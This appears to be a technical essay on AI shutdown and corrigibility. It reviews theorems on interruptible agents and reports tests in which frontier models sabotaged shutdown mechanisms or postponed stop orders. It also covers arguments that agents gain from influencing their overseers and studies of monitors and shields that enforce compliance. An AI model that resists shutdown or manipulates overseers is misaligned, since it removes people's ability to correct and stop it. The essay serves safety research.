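Nayebi's theorems assume that the agent's values are already set. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes how an agent that learns while it operates can learn to avoid interruption. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off outdoors and carries it in. The robot learns that going out brings less reward on average, so it stays inside, although nobody intended to teach it that.

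Their remedy has two parts. An interruption temporarily replaces the agent's choices with a fixed policy, such as standing still, so it isn't an event in the environment. The learning rule must then ignore these forced choices. Q-learning does so already. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward after taking action a in state s, and after each step it moves this estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

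where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over all actions there. What the agent was forced to do in s′ doesn't matter. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action that the agent actually takes next, so the interruptions lower its estimates.

Orseau and Armstrong give an example with γ = 0.5. One course of action is worth 2 without interruptions but leads through a state where the operator can interrupt the agent. If interruptions succeed there at least half the time, the value of this course falls below 1.75. A second course avoids that state and is worth 1.8. Q-learning settles on the first course and Sarsa on the second, so Sarsa learns to avoid being interrupted. A small change to Sarsa's learning rule removes the problem.

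The guarantee holds only in the limit. The agent's own choices approach those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again, but the bias need not disappear by any particular time. The agent also has to keep exploring, so the button must sometimes fail, with a probability that falls to zero over time. Orseau and Armstrong extend the result to an idealised agent that learns in any computable deterministic environment. Under the schedule they use to reduce the failure probability, that agent still ignores the button about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps.

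The Q-learning proof also assumes finitely many states, each reachable from every other. This excludes the most worrying case, in which the agent permanently disables its button, because the agent could then never return to a state where the button works. Again, the software outside the agent makes it obey by imposing the interruption.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly and are common in training language models, can be made safe in the same way. They attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to Q-learning being off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that whether a method is off-policy doesn't predict whether it ignores interruptions. One generalisation of Sarsa is on-policy but ends up behaving like Q-learning.

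### Obedience isn't enough without a watchful human

An agent can obey every order and still do harm if the order never comes. Nayebi gives an example in which the human approves everything, the task is worth −2 and stopping would have been worth −1. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, therefore define "shutdown instructability" as a property of the agent and the human together. It has three conditions:

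- Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the agent and its sub-agents shut down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the agent's behaviour leaves the human able and willing to request shutdown whenever, on the human's information, going on is worse than stopping.
- Caution: shutting down leaves the human with an expected utility of at least zero.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the agent doesn't harm the human on average. When continuing looks worse than stopping, the vigilant human asks for shutdown and the agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The outcome is therefore no worse than always stopping, which is worth at least zero by the third condition, caution. Without caution, an agent could make itself indispensable, and a vigilant human would never have a reason to stop it.

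Unlike G(o → F c), the obedience condition cannot be satisfied vacuously. Carey and Everitt write it as P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the shutdown request and S = 0 is shutdown. The do operator imposes the request on the model even if the agent's behaviour would have prevented it, so an agent that keeps people away from the button must still obey when someone presses it. They also define a weak version that covers only requests that actually occur, which an agent can satisfy vacuously by preventing requests. Their model has a single request and a single outcome, so it does not specify how long shutdown may take.

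Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a form of human control in which the agent would still do at least as well as shutting down if the human's wishes changed and the human stayed vigilant. An agent that only guesses what the human wants does not give the human this control. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out the user's real preferences and then does the opposite of what the user says. It shuts down at the right times, but a user who wanted above all to be obeyed would be worse off with it.

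Such an agent is hard to build. Carey and Everitt show that an optimiser with the three conditions as constraints would be one, if any policy meets them. But vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function, and a designer who had that function could simply tell the agent to maximise it.

### What happens if the agent's model is wrong

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a way round this. An agent that is uncertain about human preferences has a reason to obey, because an order to stop tells it something about them. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much this depends on a correct model. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework in which the agent learns the human's preferences while acting on them.)

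In Carey's game, an action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The alternative is worth 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programming error has changed the minus sign in the agent's formula to a plus. The faulty agent then values the action at 2 or 54, always more than the alternative, so no information about θ would make it obey an order to stop. In 5 per cent of games, the agent is faulty and θ is 1, so it ignores the order and causes a loss of 50. This amounts to an average loss of 2.5 per game, and no game can gain the human more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever instructions they give.

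Hard-coding the agent to shut down on request raises the human's expected result to 0.9. The advantage disappears if the agent can reach its goal by a route on which the button doesn't work. Carey tries two repairs:

- A large reward for shutting down makes the correct agent shut down as well, so nobody gains anything.
- A reward that exactly compensates the agent for shutting down works if avoiding the button costs the agent a little, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial gain.

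The theorems about uncertain agents remain true, but they assume that the agent's beliefs about θ are correct, and a sign error breaks that assumption. Carey argues for a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small verified module being right, instead of on the whole model of human values. This fits the earlier results, since a model checker can handle a module of that size.

### The dispute about incentives in 2026

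Researchers still disagree about whether agents would resist such a module. Elliott Thornley has proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers its prospects with its button unpressed will choose to prevent the press. Thorstad accepts most of the assumptions for the sake of argument and focuses on the one that says the agent cares only about results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. A general preference for carrying on doesn't settle what an agent prefers once someone has asked it to stop. Nayebi's assistant also violates the assumption that only results matter, because it loses points for acting unasked whatever the result.

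Thorstad also objects to the inference that an agent that resists shutdown would cause a catastrophe. Self-preservation helps with many goals, but an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would defeat many of those goals. He adds that the proposed solutions impose a "safety tax" on performance. This tax would be high for an assistant that must wait for approval before every action.

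On the other side, Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that anything that makes an override less likely has some value to an agent, whatever its goal. As long as people can override the agent, they might, and an override would keep it from fully achieving its goal. A benign goal removes the reason to harm people, but the agent still has a reason to influence those who can override it. If the goal is the total welfare of a population and the overseers are a tiny part of it, harming their interests reduces that total very little.

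The argument covers only agents that treat their goal as settled and see no benefit in being corrected, either about the goal or about their own mistakes. Clark says it is contested how common such agents are. The argument also doesn't cover agents with incomplete preferences, which Thornley has proposed as a solution.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Clark establishes the direction of an incentive but not its size, and Thorstad asks for premises about its size, namely which other goals the agent has and how much they weigh. The behaviour of Nayebi's assistant also depends on such weights. With weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, waiting scores at least −2 and acting unasked scores at most −3. Nobody can read such weights from an agent whose goals come from training.

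### Optimal policies and trained ones

Most of these theorems have the form "every policy that maximises U defers". Applying one to a trained model also requires showing that the model maximises U, or comes close to it in every situation it could meet. Training on U doesn't establish that, because it only adjusts the policy on situations that occur during training.

| Result | Agent it covers | What someone would have to show about a trained network |
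|---|---|---|
| Nayebi, one round, exact | perfect maximiser of the five-part score | its choice is optimal for every observation |
| Nayebi, many rounds | near-maximiser with γ below 1/11 | its score estimates are accurate in every history |
| Orseau and Armstrong | Q-learner with a table of values, in the limit | its learning converges as the table's does |
| Carey and Everitt | any policy | it obeys every request with probability 1, and the human stays vigilant |

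Like the positive theorem about deference, the impossibility results assume an agent that maximises a single reward. If a trained model doesn't do this, Nayebi's first proposition doesn't show that it will resist shutdown.

Carey and Everitt's obedience condition is the easiest to apply because it refers only to behaviour. It requires a network to shut down when requested, regardless of how the network was trained. Checking it still means examining how the network responds to requests in situations that its training may never have included.

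## What finite training and test runs can show

Suppose a tester checks how a network responds to stop requests by sending one override and recording the next N steps, during which the agent keeps making tool calls. An agent that stops at step N + 1 produces exactly this record, and so does an agent that never stops. Only the agent that stops satisfies the response property G(o → F c), but the tester cannot tell from the record which of the two is running, however large N is.

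Testers can also search for situations that cause a failure, a method called falsification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes it as effective at finding bugs but weaker than verification. Falsification can't find a violation of the response property, because no finite run is a counterexample.

### What 300 clean runs establish

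When a property sets a deadline of k steps, testers can tell from every run of that length whether the agent complied. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015) point out in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* that testers can check such properties without knowing anything about the system's inner workings.

Suppose the agent misses the deadline with probability q in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of 300 runs without a miss is (1 − q)^300, which is 4.9 per cent for q = 0.01. So after 300 such runs, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that q is below about 1 per cent. In general, n runs without a miss give a bound of roughly 3/n, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million runs.

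With a failure rate of q = 0.001 per override, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of meeting the deadline at all of the next 1,000 overrides, and its chance of never missing a deadline is zero. Unless a test shows that q is exactly zero, it can't establish the "always" in bounded response.

An agent that ignores every override in half a per cent of contexts has a 22 per cent chance of passing all 300 runs. The bound also covers only the distribution of situations that the tester sampled. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), an overview of such methods, warns that sampling can't verify systems that mix chance with free choices. When to override is a free choice, so results from randomly chosen moments may not apply to a real operator, who is more likely to intervene when something is going wrong.

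Repeating a test until it succeeds invalidates the bound. If a developer may run the 300-run test up to ten times and report the best result, an agent with q = 0.01 passes about 40 per cent of the time. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related mistake in most earlier work on the same problem. Programs collected data until the confidence interval was narrow enough, then treated the sample size as if it had been fixed in advance. The paper instead uses a sequence of intervals that is valid at every sample size at once. Its tool also needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best.

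### Why learning has the same limit

Reinforcement learning also draws conclusions from finitely many runs. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) determines which LTL formulas an algorithm can learn to satisfy with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. For any ε and δ, the algorithm must produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

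They proved that this is possible only for finitary formulas, whose truth depends on the first H steps for some fixed H. The response property isn't finitary. Neither is bounded response, because it covers overrides at any time in the future. An algorithm can learn "the agent meets the deadline for every override in the first 1,000 steps", but not the same requirement over unlimited steps.

Two small decision processes, in which the agent picks an action and chance determines the next state, are enough to show the idea of the proof. Both start in state g and have a goal h and a dead end q.

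| Action in g | Process 1 | Process 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | to h with probability p, otherwise stay | to q with probability p, otherwise stay |
| a₂ | to q with probability p, otherwise stay | to h with probability p, otherwise stay |

The objective is F h, "eventually reach h". An agent that always picks the right action reaches h with probability 1, however small p is, while one that always picks the wrong action never reaches it. Until the learner sees a move out of g, it cannot tell the two processes apart and can only guess which action is right. In at least one of the processes, it guesses wrong with probability at least one half.

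The chance that N samples include no move out of g is at least (1 − p)^N, so the learner fails with probability at least (1 − p)^N/2. Keeping this at or below δ requires

N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, that is 230 samples if p = 0.01 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Both processes have three states and two actions whatever p is, so no polynomial in the permitted quantities can bound the number of samples needed for every p. If h had to be reached within H steps, a wrong guess would matter little when p is tiny, because even the best policy would rarely succeed.

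Yang and colleagues relabel the states to extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary. For the response property, g and q can stand for waiting after an override, and h for compliance. They also ran existing learning algorithms with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the algorithms needed more samples as p fell.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The theorem requires an algorithm to succeed in every environment, so researchers have looked for assumptions about the environment that make a guarantee possible.

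Daca and colleagues assume only a known lower limit, p_min, on the probability of every possible move. Their method monitors a run until it seems trapped in a set of states. If a state in the set had an exit, the run would take it with probability at least p_min on each visit to that state, so the chance of missing it k times is at most (1 − p_min)^k. For p_min = 0.01, about 500 visits to each state give 99 per cent confidence that there is no exit. If the four-state agent goes through P and T that often without stopping, the tester has strong statistical evidence that it will never stop. Without the assumed lower limit, a finite record could not provide evidence against a liveness property.

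*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) assumes a known "recurrence time" T, chosen so that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some inescapable set twice. The behaviour repeated in such a run already matches what the system will do for ever. Given T, the algorithm finds a policy within 6ε of the best for any omega-regular objective.

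In one example, an agent must keep visiting two cells of a small grid without falling into a trap. Combined with the automaton, the grid has 12 states and T is 19. With ε = 0.05, the guarantee allows a policy 30 percentage points worse than the best, and the formula requires about 71 million samples of each state–action pair. The program took 40 minutes. Every policy the researchers saw was optimal, so the bound is probably very loose. They also give an upper limit on T for people who know only p_min. With the grid's smallest probability of 0.2, this limit is about 22 billion steps, compared with the actual value of 19.

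For a language-model agent, these assumptions would mean the following:

| Assumption | What someone would have to know |
|---|---|
| Smallest transition probability | a lower limit on the chance of anything the agent might do, in every context |
| Recurrence or mixing time | how long a run must be before it shows all the behaviour the agent will repeat for ever |
| All possible moves, without their probabilities | everything that could follow each action |

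Nobody knows these things about a current model. An engineer could enforce a minimum probability, p_min, for single tokens with a sampler that discards every token below 1 per cent. But the state is then the whole context, which grows with each token, so the tester almost never sees the same state twice. Grouping contexts into a few states such as P and T makes states repeat, but the probability of yielding then varies within each group.

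*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that doesn't need to be given p_min. It assumes a value of 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, and learns a new policy at each stage. With probability 1, there is a stage after which every policy it learns is optimal. The algorithm can't detect when it has reached that stage, because this depends on the true p_min and on the gap between the best policy and the next best. The guarantee is therefore like the property the agent is meant to learn, in that both require something to happen eventually but set no deadline.

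### Turning a formula into a reward

Most learning algorithms need a reward rather than a formula. The usual way to turn a formula into a reward is to run the environment alongside an automaton for the formula, as a model checker does, and reward the agent when the automaton visits a marked state. What the agent learns depends heavily on how the algorithm weights later rewards.

An agent whose goal is to eventually reach a state receives a discounted reward of γ^k if it first arrives at step k. Suppose the agent can respond to an override in two ways. It can halt abruptly, which stops it at step 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it running forever, or it can close its open transactions and stop with certainty at step 20.

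| Response to the override | Chance of stopping | Value for γ = 0.99 | Value for γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt abruptly | 90% | 0.891 | 0.899 |
| Close transactions first | 100% | 0.818 | 0.980 |

With γ = 0.99, training favours the abrupt halt, although it is less likely to satisfy the formula. Raising γ to 0.999 corrects this, but training favours the abrupt halt again if closing the transactions takes 200 steps. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Rajeev Alur and others that no translation of reachability into discounted rewards always preserves optimal or even near-optimal policies.

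"Infinitely often" is harder still. In 2019 Ernst Moritz Hahn and colleagues proposed ending the run with a small probability 1 − ζ at each marked visit and giving the agent a reward of 1 when this happens. Suppose overrides keep coming and each answer counts as a marked visit. With ζ = 0.99, an agent that answers the first 500 overrides and ignores all later ones averages a reward of 0.993. An agent that has a 0.95 probability of answering every override, and otherwise answers none, averages only 0.95. Training therefore favours the first agent, although it is certain to violate the formula. A ζ close enough to 1 reverses the ranking, but how close it must be depends on the environment's unknown probabilities.

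Yang and colleagues conjecture that an algorithm can learn such relaxed objectives with finite-sample guarantees if the parameter stays fixed. The guarantee would then apply to the relaxed objective, not the formula. Another translation, from 2024, uses long-run average reward and solves a series of discounted problems with γ approaching 1, so it is correct only in the limit. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reports that a more flexible reward and discounting scheme learns from fewer samples on common test environments.

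Another side effect of discounting is that training on the reward behind the value-function certificates would give an agent an incentive to prevent overrides. The formula G(o → F c) doesn't create this incentive, because it is equally true of an agent that complies after three steps and one that prevents the override altogether. But the reward is 1 only for steps without an unanswered override, so the agent that complies after three steps misses some reward while the override is unanswered, and the agent that prevents it gets a higher discounted total.

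### Tests of stop instructions

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) of Palisade Research ran the best-known tests of whether language models allow a shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials in which 13 models were given a simple task in an environment with a shutdown mechanism. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the mechanism. Some did so in up to 97 per cent of trials even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with it.

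The wording of the instruction greatly affected how often the models resisted shutdown. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials without an instruction to allow shutdown. When the researchers added one to the user's message, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3, zero for GPT-5 and 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction took priority over all others.

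Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the models had faced ambiguous instructions. BlueDot Impact published a replication with clearer wording in which o4-mini complied in all 100 runs, though 100 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports Palisade's reply that clearer wording often doesn't eliminate resistance and that deployed models will often face conflicting instructions. Thorstad objects that nothing significant was at stake in the tasks and that the problem lies largely with one model. He reads most results for the other twelve as evidence against widespread resistance. Both sides can cite the same figures because the failure rate with one wording is weak evidence of the rate with another.

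The most recent test is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), which cut recorded sessions of coding agents at random points, inserted a stop request and recorded the reply. The model could first check a signature showing that the request came from the trusted operator. The study tested seven models in 63,000 trials, using two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. The first four columns of figures show the percentage of replies that didn't comply. The last column shows how many of 32 unauthorised stop requests, planted in files or data, made the model stop when it had no signature check.

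| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Stopped by planted requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 | 12 |
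| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 23.0 | 1 |

This test is evidence about bounded response with a deadline of about one reply, or two if the model checks the signature. A failure doesn't refute the response property, since a model that postpones stopping might stop one reply later. On SWE-chat, 70.5 per cent of the failures were explicit postponements or refusals. In 18.5 per cent of the failures that the researchers could classify by reason, the model accepted the order but chose the command for postponing. A pass doesn't establish lasting compliance, G(c → (c W r)), because the researchers recorded a reply and didn't shut down a running process.

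The planted requests reveal a gap in the formula G(o → F c). An agent that stops for anyone satisfies it, even if o means only authorised overrides. To also protect the agent's work, a specification needs a safety property that forbids stopping on a forged request.

Here too, average failure rates hide higher rates under some conditions. Qwen failed on 18.2 per cent of the plainest stop requests in SWE-chat, three times its SWE-chat average. DeepSeek's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6 per cent near the start of a session to 6.1 per cent near the end.

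The zero failure rates for SWE-chat are based on about 3,000 replies per model. If the replies were independent, that would put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent, but they come from only 50 sessions. Treating each session as one observation gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 6 per cent on the share of similar sessions in which the model would fail at least once in the same set of tests. Biyani and colleagues also warn that observing no failures doesn't establish zero risk.

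They also point out that an agent that talks its operator out of ever ordering a stop would get a perfect score on their tests, which is another case of vacuous satisfaction. The Palisade tests cover part of this gap because the models could interfere with the mechanism. These tests provide evidence about G(b → F o), the requirement that every button press registers, but each trial covers only a finite run.

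Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Two other language models estimated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat, compared with 0.81 for transcripts from real use. That makes SWE-chat the best of the three for estimating behaviour in deployment, though these estimates don't show whether the tested models themselves recognised a test.

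## Monitoring and enforcement while the system runs

Tests end before an agent goes into service, and its operators will meet situations that no tester tried. A monitor is a program that checks each new state of the running agent against a formula. Like a test, it has only a finite prefix of the trace, so its use for eventual compliance depends on what it reports while the formula could still turn out true or false.

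### Three verdicts

In 2006 Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart proposed a version of LTL with three truth values for this purpose. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, apply it to AI systems. After each step the monitor gives one of three verdicts:

- Satisfied: every infinite continuation of the prefix satisfies the formula.
- Violated: no continuation satisfies it.
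- Undecided: some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

The verdicts on "the agent never deletes the backups" and F c both start as undecided. The first changes permanently to violated if the agent deletes the backups, and the second changes permanently to satisfied if the agent complies.

No finite trace settles whether the response property G(o → F c) holds, because the agent can still answer any open override and can still ignore a later one. A property is monitorable if every finite trace has some finite continuation that settles the verdict. The first two properties are monitorable, but the response property isn't.

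A monitor that also uses the system's model can sometimes reach a verdict when the observed behavior alone isn't enough. In the four-state agent, no override can follow once the agent is in S, so such a monitor could report "satisfied" at that point. If the designer had left out *yield*, the monitor could report "violated" as soon as an override arrived.

Even without a model, the monitor can produce something useful. TRAC, the tool that Alamdari and colleagues built, rewrites the formula after each step into what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. When an override arrives and the agent doesn't comply at once, G(o → F c) becomes

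F c ∧ G(o → F c).

The extra F c stays until the agent complies, and then the formula returns to its original form. The formula never reduces to true or false, so the verdict never changes. But an operator who can see the extra F c knows that an order has been open for 40 minutes, which is probably the information they need.

### Ending the trace or setting a deadline

We can get a definite verdict by treating the last recorded state as the end of the trace, as checkers of finite plans do. The record W, P, T, P then violates the response property, but W, P, T, P, S satisfies it, so the verdict depends on when recording stops. Some formulas also lose most of their meaning. For example, GF c, "the agent complies infinitely often", then means only "the agent is complying at the last state".

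Waiting until a run ends to judge open obligations works reasonably well for tasks that end by themselves, but badly for stop orders. If an agent ignores a stop order and carries on, its run doesn't end, so the monitor never judges whether it complied.

The other way is a timeout, which replaces the response property with bounded response. A monitor can detect violations of bounded response, but people may dispute who picks the deadline and on what grounds. If the timeout counts tool calls, an agent stuck inside a single call never reaches the limit. A limit in seconds catches that agent, but it may also catch an obedient one with a slow network connection. Seconds still seem the better choice for a stop button, since a false alarm there only means stopping an agent that was about to stop.

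When the timeout expires, the operator stops waiting and does something else, such as cutting off the process, without knowing whether the agent would eventually have complied.

### Checking the rules that come with agent skills

Current tools for language-model agents use both solutions. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) enforces the written rules that accompany agent skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools. It turns each tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a status and part of the output. A language model translates the skill's rules into a small formal language, and an SMT solver then checks whether the recorded events contradict a rule. If the pending call would break one, VIGIL blocks it and identifies the event at fault.

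In one recorded run, an agent processed video from a car's camera. It estimated the camera's own motion and used the estimate to pick out moving objects, but skipped the validation that the rules required between those two steps. Each call looked normal by itself and the final output passed its format check, so the fault was visible only in the order of events.

VIGIL's rule language includes "every A is followed by a B" and a version that requires B within the next ℓ events. Li and colleagues describe all their rules as safety properties over finite traces, but this is misleading for the unlimited version, because a run that hasn't yet produced B may still do so. VIGIL enforces prohibitions and preconditions before the call, but checks open obligations when the run ends and there is nothing left to block. It could therefore report an ignored override afterwards but couldn't make the agent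 obey it.

The main experiment used 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. AgentSpec and Progent are earlier tools that check one action at a time. The fourth system is a language model that reads the whole record of a run.

| System | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80 clean runs) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

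VIGIL had almost no lead on two other benchmarks, where a single call is usually enough to reveal the violation. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed violations and false alarms, was 94.2 on one, compared with 94.1 for the best competitor, and 96.3 on the other, compared with 96.0.

VIGIL can miss a violation that happens inside a script. In one case, the agent ran a script that created an archive without encryption and deleted the original file, although the rules required an integrity check first. VIGIL recorded the call to the script but none of the steps inside it. Errors in translating the rules can also cause false alarms. The translation of a rule about bulk changes to a calendar omitted the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single appointment.

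Checking a trace took 4.38 seconds on average. Of that, the language model's translation took 4.05 seconds and the solver took 0.27, so storing translated rules would remove most of the delay.

These results provide little evidence about eventualities. Li and colleagues list four representative kinds of policy: required properties of an event, authorisation, preconditions, and the integrity of the final output. None of them requires something to happen later. VIGIL may also have trouble translating an eventuality. When translating a rule, the language model may use only actions that have already appeared in the run, and VIGIL reports rules it can't express in those terms as unsupported. An agent that never stops may never produce a "stop" event, so VIGIL could report the rule that requires one as unsupported.

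In a second study, VIGIL raised 44 alerts on 216 runs of published skills, and the researchers confirmed 34. Harmless stand-ins replaced the outside commands, so VIGIL blocked calls only in a replay, not in live use. One defect in NVIDIA's skills let the agent keep submitting jobs to a GPU cluster after a failed evaluation, and NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. The researchers attribute it to a missing liveness specification, but the missing rule is a limit on retries, which is a safety property because one submission over the limit violates it.

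### Auditing with temporal logic

In TRAC, a language model labels each step with the basic statements that are true at that step, and the rewriting procedure does all the reasoning about time. If the labels are perfect, the verdicts "satisfied" and "violated" are always correct.

Alamdari and colleagues tested this on logs of agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and carried out science experiments in simulated environments. TRAC with a small model as labeller did better than the largest models judging the logs directly. The comparison favours TRAC somewhat, because the researchers determined the right answers by running the same procedure with perfect labels, so TRAC could make mistakes only in its labelling.

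A separate test of language models as judges included eventualities. The simple formula was "A happens at some point, and B happens at some later point", and the gap between A and B ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about ten steps and dropped to near-random answers. Frontier models handled this formula, but when the formula was more complex, their accuracy also fell as the gap grew. The traces were complete, so the models were answering the finite-trace question. An operator poses this kind of question when asking a language model whether an agent ever answered an order from 800 steps earlier.

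TRAC can also intervene. At each step it samples several possible continuations and estimates the chance of a violation within the next three steps. If the risk is too high, it does one of three things:

- It generates five new outputs and keeps the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds the unmet part of the formula to the agent's prompt.
- It takes the next output from a copy of the model that has instructions only to follow the rules.

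Across 40 runs per method in each environment, every combination of model and environment had a lower violation rate with at least one of these interventions, and task performance didn't fall significantly. The interventions require several extra calls to the model at every step.

For the response property, however, this form of intervention would never start. No finite continuation gets the verdict "violated", so the estimated risk is always zero. If an engineer added a deadline, the estimated risk would rise above zero only in the last three steps before the deadline expired.

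### From blocking to steering

In 2000 Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can only halt a run can enforce only safety properties. A plain stop order is an exception in practice, because halting is exactly what it requires. If an override is still pending when a timeout expires, the monitor makes F c true by halting the agent.

This no longer works if c means "stopped in a safe state" or "working on the new task", because halting an agent between a debit and a credit achieves neither. A shield that blocks every tool call after an override doesn't help, because it also blocks the credit that would complete the transfer. While a safety shield only has to remove bad choices, a liveness shield must leave the agent enough choices to reach the goal and make sure that it doesn't put off the necessary ones forever.

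Hand-written rules are the simplest form of enforcement. In 2023 Adiel Ashrov and Guy Katz added override rules to Aurora, the congestion controller with the liveness proofs. When a rule's condition held, the rule replaced the network's output. These rules are easy to read, but someone has to anticipate every situation that needs one and then show that the rules together lead to the goal.

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, compute the steering from the formula. Their shield works with a trained policy that it doesn't change, as long as the policy gives a probability for each available action. The method has four steps:

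1. Build a game graph. In each state the agent picks an action, and an opponent picks one of its possible results. The graph records which results are possible but not how likely they are. Treating the opponent as hostile gives a guarantee for every run, and treating it as random gives one with probability 1.
2. Combine the graph with an automaton for the formula. For the response property, the states that must recur are those with no open override.
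3. Compute a strategy template, which consists of three lists. Unsafe actions are forbidden. Co-live actions are allowed only finitely often. A live group is a set of actions with a condition: if the agent keeps visiting states where the group's actions start, it must keep taking actions from the group.
4. While the agent runs, adjust the policy's probabilities so that it follows the template.

If every tool call in the four-state agent returns at the next step, the template needs no unsafe or co-live actions, and its one live group contains only *yield* in P. The condition on that group is strong fairness for *yield*, which the earlier proofs had to assume and the shield enforces.

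To do so, the shield counts the visits to P since the agent last yielded. If there have been n of them, it adds γn to the probability of yielding, where γ is the enforcement parameter, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. It then removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ, and rescales again. (Unsafe actions get probability 0, and co-live actions lose γ for each time the agent has taken them.)

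The table shows the effect on a policy that yields with probability 0.1 at each visit, with θ = 0.05.

| γ | Chance of yielding at the second visit | Still running after 10 visits | Certain to have yielded by visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| no shield | 10% | 35% | – |
| 0.01 | 11% | 23% | 1,701 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 1% | 171 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.00001% | 18 |

The values in the last column come from the threshold. With γ = 0.1, the probability of another tool call has fallen to 0.9/18 = 0.05 by visit 171, so the shield removes that action and leaves only *yield*. Even a policy that would never yield without the shield has to do so by visit 191, so in this example the shield guarantees compliance by a deadline rather than just eventual compliance. The shield thus supplies the lower bound on yielding that nobody could prove for a language model in every context. It also works for a policy that becomes less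 likely to yield as it learns.

### How strongly to interfere

Anand and colleagues prove that a liveness shield can change a system's behavior very little. For any number of steps and any small ε, there are settings of γ and θ for which every finite history that could still lead to success has a probability within ε of its probability without the shield. This suits a robot that should collect rewards and recharge now and then. It is a concern for an override, because a shield with a small γ satisfies the response property yet can have no noticeable effect for an arbitrarily long time. Since γ can change during operation, an engineer could keep it low for ordinary goals and raise it when a person gives an order.

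The main experiment used 383 random grids, up to 13 cells wide, in which a robot followed a policy trained to collect as much reward as possible. The shield had to make the robot visit a target region again and again. For comparison, the researchers perturbed the policy at random. In theory, random perturbation is enough to reach the target infinitely often with probability 1, but in runs of 100,000 steps the robot seldom got there. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the target much more often. Raising γ increased the visits further and lowered the reward, which fell more steeply where the target was far from the rewards.

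The target visits are real eventualities, unlike most of the rules in the tests of language-model agents. But the researchers didn't compare their shield with others, because the code for the closest ones wasn't accessible. A second demonstration used the shield to make a simulated lunar lander land on the pad, though the lander had been trained to touch down safely anywhere. The researchers divided the lander's continuous states into a grid, so the guarantee depends on how well the grid represents the lander's motion.

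### A supervisor that wins by giving up

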